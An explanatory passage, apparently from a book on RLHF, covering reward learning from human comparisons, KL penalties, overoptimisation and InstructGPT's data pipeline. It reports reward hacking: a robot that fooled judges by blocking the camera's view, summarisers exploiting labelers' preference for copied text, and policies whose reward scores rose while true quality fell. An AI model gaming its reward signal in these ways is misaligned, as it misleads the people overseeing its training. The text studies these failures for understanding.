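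A more basic assumption is that each clip has a single score. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, no set of scores could reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting then finds the scores whose predictions best match those choices, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If people compared each pair in the circular example equally often, the three scores would be equal and the model would predict a 50% preference for every pair.

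InstructGPT's reward model applies the same formula to whole responses. In the Atari and robot tasks, the agent receives a reward at every step, even though people judged only clips. Clips worked much better than single frames in the robot tasks. Judges needed time to understand what they were seeing, so a longer clip was more useful per question, though less useful per frame.

### Comparisons or scores

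Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. There is good evidence for this outside reinforcement learning. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers. Some workers estimated numbers and others said which of two was larger. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 46% of those derived from estimates. The median worker took 84 seconds to make the comparisons and 305 seconds to make the estimates. For rating advertising taglines, the two methods were almost equally noisy. People also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time.

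Comparisons were also easier to learn from in the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues fitted one predictor to the true reward of each clip and another to comparisons. The first did much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither predictor was consistently better.

The main drawback of comparisons is that they carry little information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a choice between two clips carries one bit and can't express that both are bad. Their method learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and it matched or beat comparison-based methods on simulated robots. Ibarz and colleagues note that people give the same answer whether the two rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The Bradley-Terry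 model estimates the size of the gap from how often people disagree, so a small flaw that everyone notices produces as large a gap as a serious one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons alone therefore can't reliably identify the language model people would like best, since choosing a model may mean trading a factual error on one prompt against better style on another.

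Developers can combine progress estimates with comparisons. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot reward model on over a million recordings. They used progress estimates for successful attempts and comparisons for failed ones, whose progress is hard to quantify. They generated the comparisons automatically, for instance by playing part of a successful recording backwards and marking it as worse.

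### What the agents learned

The simulators had true reward functions, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agents and used to measure the results. They also ran versions of the experiments with a simulated judge that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a legged robot, where they were clearly better. People judging Ant were told to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be useful guidance. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This may be because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, but Christiano and colleagues also mention more mundane explanations, such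 as the scale of the rewards. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

The Atari games were harder. In Beam Rider and Pong, training on 3,300 simulated comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders the method never matched it. Human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human judges than with the real score. An agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points, but the judges gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking one.

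The experiments with new goals show most directly what the reward function contributes. Hopper learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them. The game and the learning algorithm stayed the same, and only the judges' idea of good driving changed. The researchers judged these behaviours themselves.

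The experiments with contractors took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, computing cost an estimated $25 or so, and the labels about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, reducing the number of comparisons further would not have saved much.

### When the comparisons stop

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the predictor with new ones. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that as the agent explores, the predictor must estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. If an estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek those situations out. New comparisons correct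 this because people see the new behaviour and choose the alternative.

Ibarz and colleagues found that even a good reward predictor needs continuing human feedback. They froze predictors from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of nine games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. When people kept giving feedback, they saw only temporary drops in the score. Researchers training text models also had to decide whether to keep collecting comparisons during training.

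New comparisons can't fix mistakes that the judges make. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. The judges approved, and the predictor correctly learned to predict their approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

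### Starting from demonstrations

Random play was a poor starting point in some games because it gave judges nothing useful to compare. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate an expert player and then continued with comparisons, much as developers of language models apply SFT before RLHF. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, comparisons alone had produced no progress. Using both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, however, because the expert was not very good at the game.

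They also replaced the policy gradient with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Without demonstrations and with similar numbers of simulated comparisons, scores rose from 20 to 100 on Breakout and from 0 to 1,600 on Enduro, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 on Beam Rider and from 13,000 to 5,800 on Q*bert.

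## GPT-2 trained on human choices: a pretrained language model becomes the agent

Imitating an expert player before learning from comparisons roughly halved the human time that Atari agents needed. A pretrained language model starts with even more skill, since it can already write. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the Atari method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. They also penalised the model for drifting from the original GPT-2, and later RLHF systems kept this penalty.

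### One choice out of four

In the two style tasks, people read a book excerpt and picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive of four continuations, depending on the task. In the summarisation tasks, they picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. Offering four options made better use of the time people spent reading the prompt. The reward model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, so the probability of choosing an option is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the options. For the three answers about Australia's capital, the formula predicts that people would pick "Canberra." 51% of the time.

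| Part | Style | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a book excerpt with 24 more tokens | Summarise a Reddit post or news article in up to 75 tokens |
| Agent | GPT-2, after further training on books | GPT-2, in some runs after SFT on human-written summaries |
| Reward function | A reward model fitted to 5,000 choices, minus the penalty | A reward model fitted to up to 60,000 choices, minus the penalty |
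| Learning algorithm | PPO, 2 million continuations | PPO, 2 million summaries |

The style runs used about as many human choices as a single Atari game, and about as many actions (2 million continuations of 24 tokens each, or 48 million tokens). But GPT-2 wrote readable prose before anyone had judged it, so people could compare styles from the start. In some Atari games, random play had given judges nothing useful to compare.

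The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that outputs a score, so it did not have to learn English from 5,000 choices. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognise positive text from very few labelled examples.

Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. (The paper's introduction gives a single figure of 86%.) Raising the number of choices from 5,000 to 20,000 made no clear difference. The source of the reward mattered more, because when Ziegler and colleagues trained another model using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews instead of human choices, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

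### Summaries made of copied sentences

The summarisation models trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy whole sentences, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Ziegler and colleagues call them "smart copiers" because they skipped uninformative openings. The Reddit model's summaries began with the post's first three words in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so".

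Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained only by SFT. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked the first three sentences of the text better still. But the researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers in a hurry followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

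Training had therefore worked as intended, but the judgements it used did not match what the researchers wanted. The starting model also affected the outcome. Models that went through SFT before reinforcement learning copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate.

### The KL penalty

Write ρ for the reference model, here the GPT-2 from before reinforcement learning. PPO maximised not the reward model's score r but

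R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a response the same probability as the reference model does, the logarithm is zero and nothing changes. Doubling the probability costs 0.69β, and halving it earns 0.69β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from ρ, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Its unit is the nat. In the positive-style task, Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats, which over 24 tokens comes to making each chosen token about 1.5 times as likely as before.

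They give three purposes for the penalty:

- It works as an entropy bonus, meaning that it rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid.
- In the style tasks, it defines part of the job. People judged only style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Variety alone is not enough. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

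−KL(π, ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ρ(y).

H(π) is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The second part is high when the policy's responses are likely under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues tried training on the review classifier without any penalty and got lines such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding only an entropy bonus still produced gibberish, because the second part of the penalty is what favours normal English.

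Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, a controller therefore adjusted β after each step t to hold the divergence near a target:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

β(t+1) = β(t) × (1 + 0.1 e).

If the target is 10 nats and the current KL divergence is 15, the relative error of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so β rises by the maximum of 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. If the policy stays far beyond the target, β doubles in 35 steps.

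The policy gradient formula still works with R in place of r, even though it assumes that the reward does not depend on the policy's weights and the penalty in R contains π. Differentiating the penalty adds the term −β E[ ∇ log π(y) ], which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient.

### The best policy under the penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. With one, the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

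J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ].

Define a new distribution

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z.

Substituting this into J cancels ρ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity.

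In the capital-city example with β = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50 for A, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 for B and 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54 for C. They add up to 3.26, and dividing by this sum gives the probabilities in the third row:

| Policy | A "Sydney." | B "Canberra." | C "Canberra?" | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
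| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Best for β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 1.18 |

For β = 0.5, the best policy scores 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.59 after the penalty. Always answering "Canberra." scores 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, no better than leaving the model unchanged. The penalty has a drawback on factual questions, because it also preserves some of the wrong answers.

Training may not reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate it for the review classifier by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

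### Fluent text with the reward reversed

One night, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would normally produce incoherent text, since −R contains + β log(π/ρ), a bonus for moving away from GPT-2. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled for the penalty, so that training maximised

−r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ).

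Training now rewarded the model for writing what labelers liked least while staying close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a training run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

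In the example, reversing only the sign of the reward makes the best policy proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β). With β = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12. The model now usually answers "Sydney.", still in good English.

If the penalty had stayed reversed as well, the model would have lost its fluency. Suppose GPT-2 gives some string of random symbols a probability of one in a billion. A policy that always produced this string would earn a bonus of 0.5 × log(10⁹), or about 10, which is ten times the whole range of rewards in the example. The reward thus sets the direction of training, and the learning algorithm optimized the reversed reward just as effectively. The penalty uses the reference model to keep the language fluent.

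### Judging the current model or the original one

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting choices. In offline collection, people judged only samples from the original model, before reinforcement learning began. In online collection, they kept judging samples as the policy changed, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times. The Atari experiments had shown how badly a reward predictor can fail once the agent behaves in ways people have not judged.

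Online and offline data collection did equally well on the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model 65% of the time on news and either 71% or 64% of the time on Reddit posts, since the paper's introduction and its detailed results give different figures. Online collection probably helped with summaries, but results varied considerably between training runs, and the group could not afford to repeat them.

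It was also awkward to run. An error in any component broke the whole process, and workers had to return labels within about half an hour. By the time the quality checks caught a careless worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's answers. The group decided to collect future data in large batches and train the policy against a fixed reward model between batches.

### Better summaries, then worse ones

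Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this batch method with larger models and better judgements. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, starting from SFT, on 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which was 73%.

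People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Its summaries also overlapped with the original post slightly less than those of the SFT model of the same size, so the improvement did not come from copying.

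The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as much on high-quality demonstrations to test how well SFT alone would perform.

They also tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. This effect, called overoptimisation, eventually left the reward model's scores anti-correlated with human preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries kept the rough gist of the posts but were unpleasant to read. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn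 gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". In other summaries, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge and a roommate "stubbornly keeps pocketing" rent.

### How overoptimisation scales

Tracing such curves with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion weights. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured the results with the gold model.

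With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d (a − b d),

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d).

Best-of-n sampling keeps the best of n responses, as scored by the small reward model. The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles the distance at which the score starts to fall. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

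Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in score is then a gain in true quality, so quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps.

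They also found that the KL penalty protected only by limiting how far the policy moved. At a given distance, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model than policies trained without it, but their gold scores were not measurably higher, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh judgements should help more. If a policy covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each round, their formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k. This would help explain why online collection works better, but it assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. Their setup also leaves out errors in the human judgements, such as the labelers' preference for copied sentences.

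Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ).

A policy that moves K nats from the starting model can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. The limit on K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller limit wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m responses is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

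They tested the data side of this rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The exact shape is less certain, since log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%). They selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy, and no people took part.

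Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it occurs in DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

### Reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence to get an updated probability. Here the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the better way to understand RLHF.

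To make exp(r/β) a probability, the rewards must not be positive. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the example achieves this without changing the best policy. With β = 0.5, the probabilities that A, B and C are "good" become e⁻² = 0.14, 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37. Suppose the model draws an answer from its original distribution and we learn only that it was good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was "Canberra." is

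0.3 × 1 / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 0.68,

the same figure as before. Training with the penalty minimises KL(π, π*), which statisticians call variational inference: approximating an updated distribution by the closest one that a given model can represent.

Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation is flawed because it leads to a model that produces only the top-scoring text, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They call this distribution collapse. They point out that it loses information even when a question has one right answer, because a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. In reinforcement learning terms, the KL penalty is a patch added to the reward, but it follows from the aim of updating a prior in the Bayesian account.

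They also argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades language models, while a related method works about as well as RLHF even though it minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. The evidence shows that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to reach a good distribution. But the reward is still just as important because it is part of the target, and reversing its sign would make the same inference lead to "Sydney."

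The most useful consequence is that the prompts, the reference model, the reward and β define the target distribution, while the learning algorithm only has to approximate it. A bad result can therefore come from a wrong target or a poor approximation. Other methods can approximate the same target without changing the model's weights, for example by generating several responses and discarding the unacceptable ones.

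The mathematics of training stays the same, so PPO can run exactly as before, and a faulty reward model still gives a faulty target. The Bayesian account also does not guarantee variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that complete collapse cannot occur at the optimum, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be tiny, as it is for "Sydney." when β is 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that minimising KL(π, π*) tends to concentrate the policy on one of several good solutions, and that such concentration remains common in practice.

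A prior also limits what the model can discover. *SAGE* (2026) points out that the update multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so training mostly explores responses that are already likely. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4 relative to a response with reward 0. This is enough to make "Canberra." the usual answer, but an excellent response that starts with a probability of one in a billion will still almost never be sampled.

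Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing settings for a training run. It also does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, the average reward rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

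## InstructGPT: the prompts, the starting model and the reward model

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account, the prompts, the reference model and the reward define what training should produce. Ouyang and colleagues describe all three in unusual detail for InstructGPT. They used the procedure from OpenAI's work on summaries, but their model had to do whatever customers asked for. In January 2022, InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models. According to OpenAI, these were updated versions trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

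### Where the prompts came from

Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers try out OpenAI's models. OpenAI notified customers that it could train on what they typed there, and the team used no data from customers' finished products. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 per customer and filtered personal details out of the training data. It put all of a customer's prompts in the same split, so the test prompts came only from customers with no prompts in the training data. A random split could have put near-copies of training prompts in the test set.

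At first there were few suitable prompts, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 instructions. They typed the beginning of a text for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at number three. Labelers therefore wrote the first instructions. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on the uses people had described when applying for API access. The team used these to train a first InstructGPT by SFT alone, and customers' prompts to that model then supplied most of the later data.

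| Training data | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because the team made several of them from a single instruction by changing the worked examples.

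Labelers also sorted the reward-model prompts by use. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, accounted for 45.6% of them, followed by open questions (12.4%), brainstorming (11.2%) and chat (8.4%). Classification made up 3.5% and extracting information from a text 1.9%. The prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix, and the objective J averages the reward over prompts, so nearly half of J depended on generation and about 2% on extraction.

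InstructGPT can respond poorly to kinds of prompts that were rare in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepts false premises because few training prompts contained them.

### Thirteen thousand demonstrations against a million examples

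FLAN and T0 are two collections of public language-processing tasks, such as classification, question answering and translation, with written instructions added. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection and used their reward model to choose the best version of each model. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

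InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the prompts. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 that had only been through SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Against that model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, even though both had nearly eighty times as many training examples. More of the same data would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

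Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, but classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, compared with 57% for generation and brainstorming. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as real requests. However, the datasets differed in their written answers as well as their prompts, and the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. A customer who only needed text classified might have ranked the models differently.

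InstructGPT can follow some kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. About 96% of the data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model could answer questions about programs and write a French story about a time-travelling frog. When the request for the frog story was in Swedish, it followed the instruction but wrote mostly in English. The model seems to have generalized better at following instructions than at answering in the user's language.

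### GPT-3 and what the demonstrations add

The agent is GPT-3, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. Without further training, GPT-3 can continue a prompt instead of answering it. For example, one labeler's prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. The 175-billion-weight version wrote the next step of the recipe, baking at 350°, while the labeler's demonstration listed the ingredients. Training on thousands of such demonstrations makes an answer more likely than a continuation. For the largest model, this training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining.

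Ouyang and colleagues trained two kinds of SFT model. The one they used as a baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times. Its predictions of unseen demonstrations got worse after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop training, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. One likely explanation is that the prediction test measures the probability the model gives to the labeler's exact words, although most prompts have many good answers. The team therefore chose the final baseline by reward-model score.

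Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which was trained on the demonstrations for only two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The team tried mixtures of 0%, 10% and 50%, and only 10% stood out, although the final models did not seem very sensitive to the choice. The same model was the reference for the KL penalty, so it determined both which responses the policy tried first and which responses the penalty favoured throughout training.

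### From rankings to a reward

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, provided the demonstrations and rankings. For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine responses. The labeler rated each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. The team trained the reward model on the rankings. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Labelers could declare ties, and the team left tied pairs out of training.

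The loss for one prompt x applies the Bradley-Terry formula to every pair and takes the average:

loss = − (1/N) Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with N = K(K − 1)/2.

Here y_w is the response the labeler ranked higher, y_l is the one ranked lower, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Dividing by N gives every prompt the same weight. Without this division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

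Suppose a labeler ranks "Canberra." (B) first, "Canberra?" (C) second and "Sydney." (A) last, and the reward model already gives them scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The loss is 0.31 for the pair B and A and 0.47 for each of the other two pairs, for an average of 0.42. The gradient pushes B's score up with a strength of 0.22 and A's down by the same amount. C's score doesn't change, because the comparison with A pushes it up as much as the comparison with B pushes it down.

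The team first shuffled all the pairs together, treating each as a separate judgement, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model could adjust to the same text eight times. The 36 pairs are also far from independent, because they come from one ranking. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could contain.

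Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch solved the problem. The model made one update from the whole ranking and predicted unseen choices much better. This also reduced computation, because the network scored each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in. Each batch held 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 pairs.

### One reward model and its zero point

A single reward model with 6 billion weights scored the policies of all three sizes. A model with 175 billion weights could have predicted the labelers' choices better, but PPO would have needed much more compute. PPO also uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. This network starts as a copy of the reward model, and the larger models were less suitable for this because their training was less stable. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-weight reward models led to equally strong policies. Using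 the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

Ouyang and colleagues write in their main text that this reward model started from an SFT model with a new output layer, but in their appendix that the final version started from a GPT-3 model trained on public datasets for question answering and similar tasks. They report that the starting point made little difference.

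The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The team added a constant that made the labelers' demonstrations score 0 on average. A positive reward then means roughly that a response is better than a typical human-written one. If "Canberra." were the only demonstration in the example, the rewards for A, B and C would become −1, 0 and −0.5.

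Adding one constant to all the scores can't make them comparable across prompts. Labelers never compared an answer about Australia with a story about a frog, so the loss would be the same if the reward model added 5 to the score of every frog story. Such a shift does little harm to the policy, because a baseline that depends on the prompt subtracts the extra 5.

### How good the signal was

Pairs of labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI hired a second group without a screening test and kept their judgements out of training. Labelers in that group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. In Ziegler and colleagues' earlier work, two labelers agreed only 38% of the time on positive style and 46% on Reddit summaries, but they were choosing among four options, where guessing would give 25%.

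To test whether reward models could predict the preferences of new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, then trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of new choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the habits of individual labelers. But all five groups came from one screened team, so the test provides little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people in general.

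The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% may be close to the best possible. Let q be the share of labelers who would pick the more popular response in a pair. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a model that always predicts the majority choice matches a given labeler with probability q. If q were the same for every pair, the 72.6% agreement between labelers would imply q = 0.84, so the best possible accuracy would be 84%. Agreement would also be about 72.6% if labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but then the best possible accuracy would be only about 72.6%. Other mixtures give limits between these two. The reward model was therefore somewhere between almost 0 and about 11 percentage points below the best possible accuracy, assuming that the accuracy and agreement figures describe similar comparisons.

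### What a noisy signal can teach

If "Canberra." has a reward of 1 and "Sydney." has a reward of 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labelers choose "Canberra." 73% of the time, so a single label is wrong 27% of the time. The majority of three independent labels would be right 82% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be wrong less than once in a million.

Nobody collects 101 labels for one pair, and most pairs in InstructGPT's data were labeled by only one person. But the reward model uses the same weights for all the pairs, and there were at least about 200,000 before the team removed ties. If labelers generally prefer responses that answer the question, this preference shows up in thousands of pairs, while careless mistakes mostly cancel out.

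Evidence from the summarisation project supports this. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Labels that workers had marked as uncertain still improved the reward model, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with the others did not help. Much of the disagreement came from hard comparisons. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on two summaries from the same trained policy to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons.

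Collecting more labels doesn't cancel out mistakes that lean in the same direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels record no real preference, because people make up an opinion on the spot or interpret the question differently. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. This may not contradict Stiennon and colleagues, who measured accuracy on summaries, because people can check a summary against a text, while judgements about harm depend more on values.

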